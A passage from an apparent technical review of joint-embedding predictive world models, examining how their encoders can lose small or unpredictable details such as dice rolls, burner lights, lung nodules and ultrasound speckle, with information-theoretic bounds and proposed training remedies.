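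An indicator light is at a greater disadvantage than the disc because it is smaller, it changes rarely, and most of a robot's actions don't affect it.

### Why the repair depends on what the agent can move

The repair adds inverse dynamics to the training, with a small network h that predicts each action:

extra loss = ‖h(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖²

If the latents don't show how the disc moved, the network can't infer the action, so training pushes the encoder to record the disc. The network isn't used in planning. Average success rose from 0.3 to 35 percent. It reached 99 percent on the level where the disc only has to reach a zone, rose from near zero to 16 percent on the level that requires steering an object sideways, and stayed at zero on the hardest level. When the researchers shuffled the actions so that the network had to predict the wrong ones, average success was 0.2 percent, so the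 benefit came from the information about actions and not from the additional network.

This loss gives an encoder no reason to keep a sign that the agent doesn't affect. Suppose a robot arm moves a cup while a burner's light is on across the kitchen. Once the latents give the arm's position before and after the step, the light adds no information about the action:

I(action ; light | arm before, arm after) = 0

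A crack in the cup doesn't help either if the cup moves the same way with or without it. Strohm and colleagues note that other researchers use inverse models to discard what an agent doesn't control.

The repair restored the objects in SLIM, although the action doesn't determine their positions. Strohm and colleagues present this as an empirical finding, not something their method guarantees. One possible reason is that the disc and an object move together during a push, so the object's movement gives some evidence of the action.

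An encoder could likewise learn to represent the burner's light if the training data included the robot turning the knob, because the light would help to identify that action. The encoder might then also register a burner that a person had left on. Skilled behaviour that responds to the light could have a similar effect, as it did for Pendharkar's random bit. But recordings of a robot that only carries cups would provide neither kind of evidence.

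### Speckle in heart scans

Small differences matter in medical scans, which makes the scans a test of the argument for dropping detail. An ultrasound image is covered in speckle, a grainy pattern that forms because reflected sound waves reinforce each other at some points and cancel out at others. Nobody can predict the grains in a hidden part of the image from the rest, and in heart scans they make the heart's outline harder to see.

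In *EchoJEPA*, Munim, Fallahpour and colleagues (2026) treat speckle as noise that a JEPA should ignore. They adapted V-JEPA 2 to ultrasound videos of the heart and compared it with a model that reconstructs hidden pixels. Both used the same network design, the same 525,000 videos and the same amount of computing. They then froze the encoders and trained identical small networks to read the latents:

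| Task | Latent prediction | Pixel reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of blood pumped out per beat, average error | 5.97 points | 8.15 points |
| Pressure in the right side of the heart, average error | 5.01 mmHg | 5.36 mmHg |
| Recognizing which of 12 standard views a video shows | 85.5% | 40.4% |

This is a clear win for latent prediction on real data. The experiment doesn't isolate speckle as the reason, but the result is what we would expect from LeCun's argument. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports a similar result on brain scans, where a JEPA outperformed reconstruction methods such as MAE under equivalent settings.

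But doctors also use speckle to measure how the heart moves. As *Echocardiographic quantification of myocardial function using tissue deformation imaging* explains, each region of heart muscle has its own speckle pattern, which stays fairly stable through the beat. Software can therefore follow a patch of speckle from frame to frame and calculate how the muscle stretches and shortens. *Examination of cardiac functions during acute attack and remission period in children* describes the patterns as 20 to 40 pixels in size. The main result is the strain, or relative change in length:

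strain = (L − L₀) / L₀

If a 50-millimetre segment of muscle shortens to 40 millimetres, its strain is −20 percent. The review *Epicardial and Visceral Adipose Tissue and Global Longitudinal Strain* notes that speckle tracking can detect minute movements of the tissue. An encoder that removed the speckle would remove the marks that the tracking software follows.

Munim and colleagues expect their training to suppress speckle and to strengthen structures that stay coherent over time. But speckle also stays coherent over time, which is why speckle tracking works. It is unpredictable mainly in space, and a model that had seen a patch a moment earlier could predict much of its speckle. V-JEPA 2's masks hide the same part of every frame, so the model can't copy the pattern from an earlier one, just as it couldn't copy the expiry date on a still carton.

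None of the three tasks measures strain, so the results don't show whether EchoJEPA lost the information needed to estimate it. A model might estimate the overall shortening of the heart from the outline of its wall, but estimating how one small region of muscle deforms would probably be harder. Researchers could test whether the latents retain this information by training a network to predict strain from the frozen latents and comparing its predictions with ordinary speckle tracking.

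Other supposed noise in ultrasound can be informative too. In *US-JEPA*, Radhachandran, Ivezić and colleagues (2026) count acoustic shadows among the uninformative features that depend on how someone took the scan. *Wrong Organ, Right Physics* (2026), which concerns lung scans for tuberculosis, makes a similar point about shadows and attenuation, the weakening of sound as it passes through tissue. It cites LeCun's argument that a JEPA can discard unpredictable detail. Yet Munim and colleagues mention that calcifications, like ribs, cast shadows, and a calcification may be what a doctor is looking for. *IQ-JEPA* (2026) trains a JEPA on raw ultrasound signals to estimate attenuation, though it still regards pixel reconstruction as a poor fit for speckle.

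### Lesions that the surrounding tissue doesn't reveal

A small lesion is hard to predict and, unlike speckle, takes up little of the image. Healthy lung tissue looks much the same whether or not there is a nodule a few centimetres away. If a model divides a scan into cubes 24 millimetres wide, a nodule 6 millimetres across fills only 0.8 percent of one cube.

*Rad-JEPA 3D* (2026) argues for latent prediction in CT, a three-dimensional X-ray scan, on the usual grounds that fine texture and noise carry little anatomical meaning. But a lesion is a departure from normal anatomy, so a model can represent normal anatomy very well and still miss the lesion.

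In *The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging*, Drexel, Kainz and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA on 113,611 CT scans and examined what it predicted for hidden regions. The training masks hid the finding completely in 61.5 to 81.4 percent of cases, depending on the type of disease. Even in scans with known findings, cubes containing disease made up 0.041 to 0.704 percent of those the model had to predict. If all cubes would otherwise have equal errors, and ignoring disease doubled the error on the cubes containing it, the average loss would rise by 0.04 to 0.7 percent.

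The best guess for a hidden region is an average. If μ_F is the typical latent with a finding, μ_N the typical latent without one, and π the probability of a finding given the visible tissue, then a model trained on squared error should predict

π μ_F + (1 − π) μ_N

If 2 percent of patients with similar surrounding tissue have a nodule in that place, the prediction is 98 percent normal tissue. Drexel and colleagues observed this kind of shift towards normal tissue. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a linear probe's score for identifying disease fell from 0.388 with the actual latents to 0.271 with the predicted ones, while its score for anatomy fell only from 0.921 to 0.873. Predicted latents for diseased regions moved on average 34.7 percent of the way towards those of healthy tissue in the same organ, and those for healthy regions moved 13.6 percent of the way in the other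 direction. The kidney was an exception, where healthy regions moved more than lesions did.

These figures describe the predictor's estimates of tissue that isn't in its input. They don't show that the encoder misses visible lesions, and a doctor would give the encoder the whole scan. In tests on whole scans, the encoder was competitive with the best alternatives.

But a good score on whole scans can be misleading. Drexel and colleagues removed every final latent that overlapped a lesion and ran the classifier again. For four of the seven types of disease, this reduced the classifier's margin between sick and healthy scans by at most 0.45 percent. The encoder may have spread information about the lesion to neighbouring cubes, but the classifier may also have relied on other clues. For five types of disease, the scanner settings or the patient's other diagnoses alone predicted the disease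 with 0.68 to 1.24 times the encoder's skill. If the classifier relied on scanner settings, it could do much worse at a hospital that used different ones.

### How well encoders represent small findings

In *JECT*, Ko, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the encoder itself on chest CT scans with nothing hidden. They measured how often a probe gave a higher score to a place with a lesion than to one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a JEPA trained only on images, the probe reached 0.886 on larger findings but 0.768 on 394 findings smaller than 14 millimetres.

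Ko and colleagues trained another encoder that also had to predict the content of each section of the radiologist's report. Without receiving reports during the test, it scored 0.882 on the small findings and 0.959 on the larger ones. The scans therefore contained evidence of the lesions that training on images alone had left unused. Ko and colleagues found that the image-only encoder reached a ceiling during training, and did not lose information about lesions that it had learned earlier. In the dinosaur game, however, the encoder first represented the dinosaur and later lost it.

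Their experiments also help to separate size from unpredictability. Reports describe a nodule whether or not the surrounding tissue predicts it, so predicting the report addresses the second problem. For the first, Ko and colleagues added connections that carry fine detail into the coarser layers of the encoder, where a small structure might otherwise disappear in an average. They then removed one feature at a time from the complete model:

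| Version | Recognizing 44 kinds of finding in a whole scan | Locating small lung nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.808 | 0.804 |
| Without predicting the report | 0.757 | 0.742 |
| Without the connections for fine detail | 0.798 | 0.729 |
| Trained on images alone | 0.703 | 0.682 |

Predicting the report mattered about five times as much as the connections for whole scans, but slightly less than the connections for locating nodules. An encoder can evidently fail on a nodule because its training doesn't reward it for recording one, or because the nodule blurs into its surroundings before it reaches the later layers.

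Results from brain scans suggest that when a linear or lightly trained reader can't recover a detail well, the detail isn't always permanently lost. *Contrastive Joint-Embedding Prediction for Representation Learning in Structural MRI* (Mager and Hansen, 2026) compares a JEPA with a contrastive encoder, which is trained to give similar latents to two views of the same brain and different latents to different brains. Mager and Hansen trained a small network on each frozen encoder to outline tumours and measured the overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect. With 5 percent of the labelled scans, the JEPA scored 0.43 and the contrastive encoder 0.52. When they used all the labelled scans and trained the encoders too, the scores were 0.70 and 0.71.

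Both encoders had learned from healthy brains, so tumours hidden during training can't explain the JEPA's lower score. Whole tumours are also much larger than the nodules in Ko and colleagues' test. Further training with labels nearly closed the gap, but a planner's frozen encoder doesn't get that training.

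## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nobody can read a die before the throw, an expiry date under a thumb, or a lung nodule from the healthy tissue around it. In each case some context leaves a detail open, and somebody needs to know it. Across all the cases so far, the details differ in how long they last, who can change them and how much of the image they fill:

| Detail | Context that leaves it uncertain | Does it last once seen? | Can the agent change it? | Share of the image | Why it matters |
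|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television behind a robot arm | Earlier frames | No | No | Up to most of it | It usually doesn't |
| Random bit that sets the reward | Earlier frames | No | No | 6% | It decides which action pays |
| Die in a board game | Frames before the throw | Until the next throw | Yes, by throwing or turning it | 0.2%, if 10 pixels wide | It determines the next move |
| Expiry date on a carton | The carton with the date hidden | Yes | No | 0.8% | Old milk can make people ill |
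| Which mug it is | A closed cupboard | Yes | No | Varies with distance | The owner wants that one |
| Whether a glass is used | Any picture of the glass | Yes, but invisibly | Yes, by washing it | 0% | The next drinker may catch a cold |
| Burner light on a stove | Frames before someone turns the knob | Until someone turns the knob | Only if it can reach the knob | 0.03% | A hot burner melts plastic |
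| Disc in the pushing task | None, if the model receives the action | It moves with each action | Yes | 0.35% changes per step | The task is to move it |
| Lung nodule | The surrounding tissue | Yes, throughout the scan | No | Under 1% of one 24 mm cube | It may be an early cancer |
| Speckle in a heart scan | The rest of the same frame | Mostly, through a heartbeat | No | Most of it | It shows how the muscle stretches |

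The television and the random bit have the same entries for context, persistence and control, but only the bit matters to the goal. Size doesn't determine whether a detail matters either, since an expiry date matters despite covering almost none of a photo of a fridge, while the speckle that covers most of a heart scan doesn't.

A different training context could help only if the detail persists from one frame to another. An earlier frame can reveal the date or the mug's pattern, but not the random bit. Frames from before a die is thrown don't reveal the result either, but once the die lands, the result stays the same until the next throw, so an earlier frame from that period can reveal it.

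The burner light and the disc are usually easy to predict, but training can lose them anyway because they change so few pixels.

Some details in a goal image just happen to be there when someone takes it. A photo of a mug on a shelf may also show a television programme and a die with six on top. If the latent records the programme, the ranking of plans doesn't change, because no action affects the programme and any mismatch adds the same amount to every plan's cost. If the latent records the die, the robot may turn it to six even though the person only wanted the mug on the shelf. An encoder that dropped both details would serve that person better.

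Recording the burner light has limited benefit for the same reason. If the robot can't reach the knob, a mismatch in the light adds the same amount to every plan's score. Recording the light then helps only if the predictor has learned what a hot burner does to a plastic bowl, or if the planner has a separate rule about hot burners.

### When dropping unshared content is safe

There is a theory of when an encoder can safely drop whatever two views of a scene don't share. A view is any partial record of the scene, such as a video frame, a crop of a photo or a sound recording. Sridharan and Kakade, in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning* (2008), assumed that either view alone carries nearly all the information about the task:

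I(Y; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε and I(Y; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε

X₁ and X₂ are the two views, and Y is what the task requires, such as the right button to press. I(Y; X₁ | X₂) is a conditional mutual information. It measures how many bits of uncertainty about Y the view X₁ removes for someone who has already seen X₂:

I(Y; X₁ | X₂) = H(Y | X₂) − H(Y | X₁, X₂)

ε is the most information about Y that either view can add to the other. Neither view has to determine Y completely, as long as both give roughly the same information about it. Two photos of an object from different angles usually meet this condition when the task is to name the object, and so do a document and its translation when the task is to identify the topic.

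Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, applied the assumption to encoders that learn without labels. Let Z be a latent that keeps everything X₁ shares with X₂ and as little else as possible. They proved that

I(Z; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y) − ε

so dropping the unshared content costs at most ε bits of information about the task.

Suppose X₁ is the current video frame and X₂ is the next one. In one video a robot walks in front of a television, and the task depends on which of eight equally likely poses the robot is in. Its gait is regular, so the next frame also reveals the current pose. In the other videos the task is the button game, in which the agent has to match the current roll of a die:

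| Scene | H(Y given the next frame) | H(Y given both frames) | I(Y; X₁ given X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot walking in front of a television | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Die thrown anew before every frame | 2.58 | 0 | 2.58 |
| Die thrown once every 20 frames | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

The assumption holds exactly for the robot. An encoder can drop the television programme, however many bits it contains, and still keep all three bits about the pose. With a new throw of the die before every frame, ε has to be at least 2.58. The latent is then guaranteed to keep at least 2.58 − 2.58 = 0 bits about the roll, so it could keep none.

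The last row assumes that the next frame shows whether someone has just thrown the die. Only one pair of frames in 20 has a throw between them, so the average is 2.58/20. If training uses frames 20 steps apart, every pair has a throw between them and the average returns to 2.58. So even with the same die and task, whether it is safe to drop unshared content depends on how the designer pairs the views.

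The assumption also fails when a mask covers the expiry date, because the hidden patch then holds 8.5 bits about the date that the context lacks. Tsai and colleagues name excessive masking and noise that covers the object as failure cases. They consider the assumption mild for ordinary changes to a photo, which alter its style but not its content. However, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review that LeCun co-wrote, calls the assumption "highly constrained" because it requires all the views to share all the relevant information.

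### Tasks that need what the views don't share

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, worked out exactly how much such a latent loses. If Z contains only what the views share, then

I(X₁; Y) = I(Z; Y) + I(X₁; Y | X₂)

For the die thrown before every frame, this gives 2.58 = 0 + 2.58. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, call the loss across both views the "uniqueness gap" and connect it to mistakes. If S is the information about the task that both views share, the best possible classifier has an error rate of at most

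1 − exp(S − H(Y))

with information measured in nats. For the die, S is 0 and H(Y) is ln 6, so the bound is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6. That is exactly how often an agent that hasn't seen the roll presses the wrong button.

These results describe an ideal encoder that keeps only shared information. To test whether real encoders come close, Wang and colleagues trained some to match randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the same photo, and others to also reconstruct their input. Both kinds classified 85.8 percent of images correctly on CIFAR10, the collection of small photos that supplied the training data. But reconstruction raised accuracy from 42.8 to 54.2 percent on flower species and from 92.4 to 95.8 percent on traffic signs. Recolouring may explain part of the improvement, since two recoloured copies of a flower no longer share its original colour.

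Longer training on CIFAR10 lowered accuracy on the other collections, as we would expect if the encoder was still losing unshared detail. But when Wang and colleagues trained a larger encoder on ImageNet, reconstruction added only about one point on flowers and traffic signs. Broader training data may therefore prevent much of the loss.

The loss can be much larger when the views have little in common. *Asymmetric Multimodal Learning* (Shihata, 2026) pairs a picture of simple objects with a question, such as how many blue cubes are behind the cylinder. With encoders trained only to match the two, 21.25 percent of answers were correct. Reserving part of each latent for unshared content raised this to 39.61 percent, while adding reconstruction instead raised it only to 27.96 percent. Consecutive video frames share far more than a picture and a question do, so this is a harsher test than a world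 model usually faces.

The example also involves information that neither view has by itself, because the answer depends on the picture and the question together. Whether milk has expired is the same kind of information, since it depends on both the printed date and today's date. Preserving such information is still difficult. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review, describes a recent method that raised accuracy on a controlled test of this ability from 71.4 to 77.0 percent.

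### Shared content can disappear too

Even if two views share everything a task needs, training may not keep it. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, made videos of a handwritten digit moving over a photograph. The first view was a series of frames, and the second was a single later image that shared only the content they chose. After training, linear classifiers tried to identify the digit and the type of background from the frozen latents. Each had ten classes, so guessing gives an error of 90 percent:

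| What the views share | Digit error | Background error | Error in locating the digit, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

The first three rows fit the theory, since each encoder did best on the content that its views shared. In the last row the views share all three, so the theory permits a latent that serves every task. But the encoder learned the background and lost the digit almost completely. Tian and colleagues suggest that this happened because the background holds more bits and an encoder can match the views by the background alone. JEPAs failed in a similar way when a dot moved over a fixed background.

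*Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) gives an inequality that covers both kinds of loss:

I(X₁; Y | Z) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Z) + I(X₁; Y | X₂)

The left side is the information about the task that the frame contains and the latent lacks. It can come from shared content that the encoder didn't keep, which I(X₁; X₂ | Z) measures, or from content that the other view doesn't have, which I(X₁; Y | X₂) measures. When a die is thrown before every frame, all of the loss is content that the other frame doesn't have. The next frame and the action reveal where the disc was, so both views contain its position and the loss comes from the encoder. The burner light is mostly like the disc. Better pairs of views could help with a hidden date, but they won't help with a disc that the encoder leaves out of both latents.

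### Serving many tasks on average

A defender of the design could accept all of this and reply that a general encoder has to work well across many tasks, not just for one cook's milk, and that anyone with an unusual need can train it further.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) provides a theory for the first half of this answer. It proves that, when the later tasks are unknown, the best distribution for latents is a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. LeWorldModel's anti-collapse term pushes its latents toward this shape.

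A linear probe with a penalty on large weights illustrates the benefit of equal spread. Suppose the penalty makes the probe recover a share v/(v + 0.1) of any feature whose variance in the latent is v. If two features both have a variance of 1, the probe recovers 91 percent of each. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, it recovers 95 percent of the first feature but only 50 percent of the second, which hurts performance on a task that depends on the second. Equal spread would therefore help with the jar label that an encoder recorded too faintly for the planner to use.

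Spreading the latent evenly wouldn't help with a label that the encoder has dropped. Balestriero and LeCun's proof for linear probes compares latents that "capture the same intrinsic features" and differ only in how strongly they record them. A latent can be perfectly evenly spread even if every direction depends only on the gripper's height and the angle of the light. Balestriero and LeCun also write that designers usually find it natural to choose views that share the relevant content, which assumes that the designer knows what is relevant.

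Performing well "on average" also requires deciding which tasks to average over. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) makes this choice explicit by deriving the best distribution of latents from an assumed distribution of tasks. The even spread follows from assuming that no direction is more likely to matter than another. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* objects that an even spread is advantageous only in the worst case over all possible tasks, while natural tasks have structure. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) adds that if the structure of the tasks is unknown, no single fixed shape is the natural choice.

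An average can also hide a rare danger. If a burner is on in 1 percent of frames, whether it is on carries only 0.08 bits of information, about a thirtieth as much as a die roll. Suppose a robot does 1,000 chores, one of which depends on the burner light, and its encoder drops the light, so it gets that chore wrong half the time. It still succeeds at 99.95 percent of its chores on average. But if an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm and a mistake about the burner starts a kitchen fire that does 10,000, the robot's expected harm is 5,000 units, compared with 100 for a clumsier robot that keeps the light but fails at 100 ordinary chores.

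The second half of the answer, about further training, is right if that training changes the encoder. Brain-scan encoders nearly closed their gap on tumours this way. Balestriero and LeCun also found that training directly on galaxy images beat adapting a large general encoder, so specialised training can be practical even with modest data. But if the encoder stays frozen, nothing trained on top of it can recover a lost detail. For any function g of the latent,

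I(Y; g(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z)

Shihata proves the same limit for networks that combine the latents of two views. Further training also requires someone to notice that the detail is missing. A hospital that wants to detect tumours knows what to test for and has labelled scans, but a family whose robot has never used the stove has no failures to learn from, and the first failure may cause a fire.

### Two coins with the same statistics

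It would be convenient if a better training objective could work out from the video itself which unpredictable details matter. In general this is impossible. Suppose two households each film a table on which somebody tosses a red coin and a blue coin every second. In one household the red coin decides who washes the dishes, and in the other the blue coin does. The washing happens off camera, and nobody at the table reacts. Let M be the coin that matters. Both households produce the same videos with the same probabilities:

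p(video | M = red) = p(video | M = blue)

If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, they are still equally likely after any amount of video, so I(M; video) = 0. Anything computed from the video alone, such as a coin's entropy, its prediction error or the information it gives about later frames, also gives no information about M. A score that picks the red coin is right in only one of the two households.

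In Pendharkar's experiments, plain latent prediction did equally badly on the random bit that set the reward and the one that didn't, because its training never used the reward. Recording the robot's actions doesn't solve the problem either. A variant designed to keep what the agent controls averaged 0.67 on controllable bits, whether or not they affected the reward, and only one of its three runs kept them reliably.

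An encoder that kept both coins would serve both households. More generally, Kim states that a latent holding the exact probabilities of every hidden state is enough to plan for any reward that depends on those states, given accurate models of the world. But an encoder for real video would have to keep nearly everything to achieve this, which LeCun's design is meant to avoid.

Tian and colleagues met this problem in practice when they tried to learn which content two views should share. Without labels, their method's results varied widely from run to run, and they suspected this was because it had no information about the task. On ordinary colour images, adding 5,000 labelled examples raised average accuracy from 82.4 to 86.0 percent and cut the standard deviation from 3.2 points to 0.6.

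Impossibility results of this kind can sound more damaging than they are. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) discusses the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible data. According to the essay, the theorem has limited practical impact because real training always includes assumptions and hidden forms of supervision. Video has plenty of both, because people point cameras at things they care about and react to what they see. For example, if the loser of the toss groaned on camera, the coins would no longer have the same statistics, and an encoder might learn to keep the coin that came before the groan.

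These clues reflect the goals of the people in the recordings, which may differ from those of the person using the robot. A family without allergies may never react on camera to the word "peanuts" on a jar, but a guest with a peanut allergy needs the robot to notice the word at the first meal.

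## Training changes that keep the detail

Video alone can't show whether the red coin or the blue coin decides who washes the dishes. A training method can still work for both households if it keeps both coins, though this takes up room in the latent and makes the latent harder to predict. A method can also use information from outside the video that depends on the right coin, such as a label or a reward. Most of the changes researchers have proposed to the JEPA loss do one of these two things, but a well-known one, the random variable z, does neither.

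### Reconstruction together with prediction

Scardecchia and Yang train an encoder on two losses at once:

loss = (1 − λ) × reconstruction loss + λ × prediction loss

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the frame from its latent, so the reconstruction error stays higher if the encoder leaves out which face a die shows.

In their test with 2 position numbers and 100 noise numbers, training on the combined losses with λ = 0.5 and a latent of 100 numbers let a decoder reconstruct the observation nearly as well as training on reconstruction alone. The error in predicting the next latent was almost 50 times lower. The encoder also recovered the position at every latent size, which it did not do when trained on reconstruction alone.

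A latent can hold this much noise and still be easy to predict, probably because the encoder records the noise much more faintly than the position. Noise makes up about 98 percent of the variance in the observations, so a 50-fold reduction leaves about 2 percent in the latent. A faint record can keep both the prediction loss and the reconstruction loss low. For example, if the latent records a coin toss as +s or −s, the prediction error is s², which is 0.01 at s = 0.1, compared with 1 at s = 1. The decoder can still amplify the faint record and draw the right face.

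This only partly solves the problem for a planner. If one of the 100 noise numbers were a roll that decided a game, a network trained on the latents could recover it. But the roll would account for only about 0.02 percent of the variation in the latent, so it would barely affect the rankings of a planner that ranks plans by latent distance.

On real video, the two losses conflict. Scardecchia and Yang further trained a pretrained autoencoder (an encoder and decoder that together reproduce images) on robot videos, then trained a video generator on its frozen latents. With latent prediction added, the autoencoder needed about 35 times as many updates to reach the same reconstruction quality. With a fixed number of updates, raising λ from 0 to 0.7 cut the share of the latent's variance left unexplained by a linear predictor from 21 to 7 percent but raised the reconstruction error by 54 percent.

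They eased this conflict by giving the decoder a past frame as well as the latent. The decoder can copy whatever hasn't changed from the past frame, so the latent has to supply only the rest. At every λ, this lowered the reconstruction error by 17 to 25 percent. The generated videos improved too (pixel errors are mean squared errors times 1,000):

| Autoencoder training | Pixel error, unfamiliar robot setups | Pixel error, end of long videos | Error in predicting the next latent |
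|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, ordinary decoder | 36.2 | 47.9 | 0.232 |
| Reconstruction, decoder with past frame | 31.5 | 44.6 | 0.212 |
| The same, plus latent prediction | 27.5 | 39.1 | 0.046 |
| The same, plus inverse dynamics | 27.9 | 39.4 | 0.155 |

They also ran three robot control programs inside the generated videos and had a vision-language model judge whether each task succeeded. For a fast version of the generator, the correlation between these success rates and those of real robots was 0.67 after training with latent prediction and 0.21 after training with the ordinary method. This comparison used one training run per method.

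However, giving the decoder the past frame reduces the reward that ordinary reconstruction would provide for keeping permanent details in the latent, such as expiry dates and the pattern on a mug. If a jar's label is visible in the past frame, the decoder can copy it from there, and the latent no longer needs it. The generated video will still show the label, so a system that inspects the video could read it, but a planner that compares latents could not. The latent still has to supply the result of a die that has just landed, because the past frame doesn't show it.

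Small details such as a burner light remain at risk with either decoder, whatever the value of λ.

### A random variable for what the context leaves open

LeCun's design has a variable z for whatever the context can't determine, such as which branch of a fork a car will take. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, made z random in a model called S-JEPA, which predicts the latents of hidden image regions. During training, one small network computes a probability distribution q for z from the latents of both context and target. Another computes a distribution p from the context's latent alone. The loss is

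loss = average of ‖s_y − g(s_x, z)‖² + β × KL(q ‖ p)

where s_x and s_y are the latents of the context and the target, g is the predictor, and the average runs over values of z drawn from q. The KL divergence measures how far q departs from p, so it charges for information about the target that z carries. When the model is in use there is no target, and it draws z from p.

The coin shows what this achieves. Simplify z to a single bit, and suppose that q puts all its probability on the actual result while p gives heads and tails half each. The divergence is then ln 2, or about 0.69:

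| What the model does | Prediction error | Charge for z | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the coin, has no z | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Records the coin, uses z | 0 | 0.69β | 0.69β |
| Drops the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If β is below about 1.4, z reduces the loss added by recording the coin's face. But leaving the face out still adds no loss, so the objective doesn't train the encoder to keep it. z can't restore the face either, because q depends on the latents and not on the image. If the target's latent lacks the face, none of the futures the model samples will show heads or tails.

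As in V-JEPA 2, gradients don't pass through the target's latent, so even a very useful z doesn't directly train the target encoder to record more detail.

The results suggest that z may still reduce the pressure to drop detail somewhat. With the larger of two network sizes, a linear probe on S-JEPA's latents counted objects correctly in 89.4 percent of images, compared with 85.6 percent for I-JEPA. Giakoumoglou and colleagues attribute this to an encoder that keeps more of the scene's geometry. But on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal species that often differ only in small features, S-JEPA's accuracy was 44.3 percent, compared with 48.4 percent for I-JEPA. These main comparisons used a single training run, and none of the tests involved printed text or planning.

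The extra network adds only 1 percent to the model's size. It makes it possible to estimate the uncertainty in each part of an image by drawing 50 values of z and measuring how much the predictions vary. This variation had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual error across all image patches, but the average correlation within a single image was only 0.16. It is therefore a rough guide to which images are hard to predict, but does poorly at locating the errors within an image.

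*VJEPA* takes a different approach and predicts a probability distribution over the target's latent:

loss = average of −log p(z_T | z_C) + β × KL(q(z_T | target) ‖ N(0, I))

Here z_C and z_T are the latents of the context and the target, q is the distribution that the encoder assigns to the target's latent, and N(0, I) is the standard normal distribution. If the latent distinguishes heads from tails, the best prediction gives each a probability of one half, which adds about ln 2 to the first term. Moving the latent one way for heads and the other way for tails also takes q further from N(0, I), which raises the second term. An encoder that leaves out the result of the coin flip avoids both increases.

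The paper counts this as a success, reporting that the method filters out highly variable distractors. It also proves that the best solution can't give every context the same latent. But the proof assumes that the target latents already differ, and it rules out only total collapse, so a model whose latents leave out only the coin is still consistent with the result.

Stochastic MuZero kept information about dice rolls because it was also trained to predict the value of the resulting positions. Similarly, a random variable is useful for planning a throw once another part of the training has made the encoder keep information about which face the die shows.

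### Heads trained on object positions

LeCun suggested adding heads that output variables known to matter. Zhu and colleagues tried this on their task, which has a red ball to steer and a white ball that bounces around by itself. LeWorldModel's latent distances had not reflected the red ball, so the researchers added a small network that estimates each ball's bounding box (its centre, width and height) from the latent. If the latent lacks the red ball's position, the network makes errors, and training to reduce them changes the encoder.

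Identical objects complicate this, because no order for their boxes is the right one. With two identical balls at positions 1 and 3, a network that answers "3 and 1" shouldn't count as wrong. Adding the positions removes the order, but then balls at 1 and 3 give the same total as two balls at 2. Zhu and colleagues therefore add up waves instead:

cos 1 + cos 3 ≈ −0.45

cos 2 + cos 2 ≈ −0.83

The sum usually changes when the balls move, but not when they only swap places. The full target has 18 such sums, computed from sines and cosines at several frequencies.

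With the head, the planner brought the red ball within a pixel of its target in 92.4 percent of trials, compared with 1.1 percent without it. With six other balls in the scene, the figures were 67.2 and 1.9 percent. On four standard tasks where LeWorldModel already worked, the head added 2 to about 5 points. The researchers remove the head after training, so it adds no computation during planning.

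The correlation between latent distance and the red ball's movement rose from about zero to 0.43, but the correlation for the white ball fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.33, so naming one object can make the latent space capture less about another.

A head can also protect unpredictable details. The heads that LeCun described read the predicted latent, which can't contain the result of a toss that hasn't happened yet. Zhu and colleagues also apply theirs to the latent of the frame itself. A similar head trained on the face of a die would reward an encoder for recording an unpredictable roll, though a faint record might be enough, as it would be for a decoder.

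The main drawback is that somebody has to choose the quantities and supply their values. The researchers chose the objects and took the boxes from simulators. They suggest using an object detector for real video, but they haven't tested this. A detector could find mugs and jars, but getting the milk's expiry date would take a text reader, and learning whether a spot on a scan is cancer would take a doctor's label. Radiology reports contain such labels, which is why predicting them helped Ko and colleagues' encoder find small lesions.

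The sum of waves doesn't change if the used glass and the clean glass swap places, so this head doesn't train the encoder to track which is which.

### Object slots

Even when a latent contains an object, latent distance may give it too little weight. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, address this by dividing the scene into parts. A slot is a list of numbers that describes what one part looks like, and its mask says how strongly that part is present in each patch of the image. The model approximates the latent of patch n as

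z_n ≈ m₁ₙ s₁ + m₂ₙ s₂ + … + m₁₆ₙ s₁₆

where s₁ to s₁₆ are the slots and the m's are the mask values, which add up to 1 in each patch. Training reduces the difference between the two sides and discourages slots from resembling one another. A cup can then have its own slot and mask, so the model can represent the cup's movement as a change in the mask.

The planner compares the masks of the predicted outcome with those of the goal image using optimal transport, which measures how far each mask must move to reach its place in the goal. Suppose a cup fills one patch, and the prediction and the goal put it in different patches. A patch-by-patch comparison gives the same difference whether the cup is two patches away or six. Optimal transport using squared distance gives 4 and 36, so the planner can favor predictions that bring the cup closer to its place in the goal.

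Wen and colleagues tested the method on 108 robot-arm tasks and compared it with V-JEPA 2.1, the encoder it starts from. They also tested V-JEPA 2.1 with the new model's predictor, which can look up similar movements from earlier in the recording:

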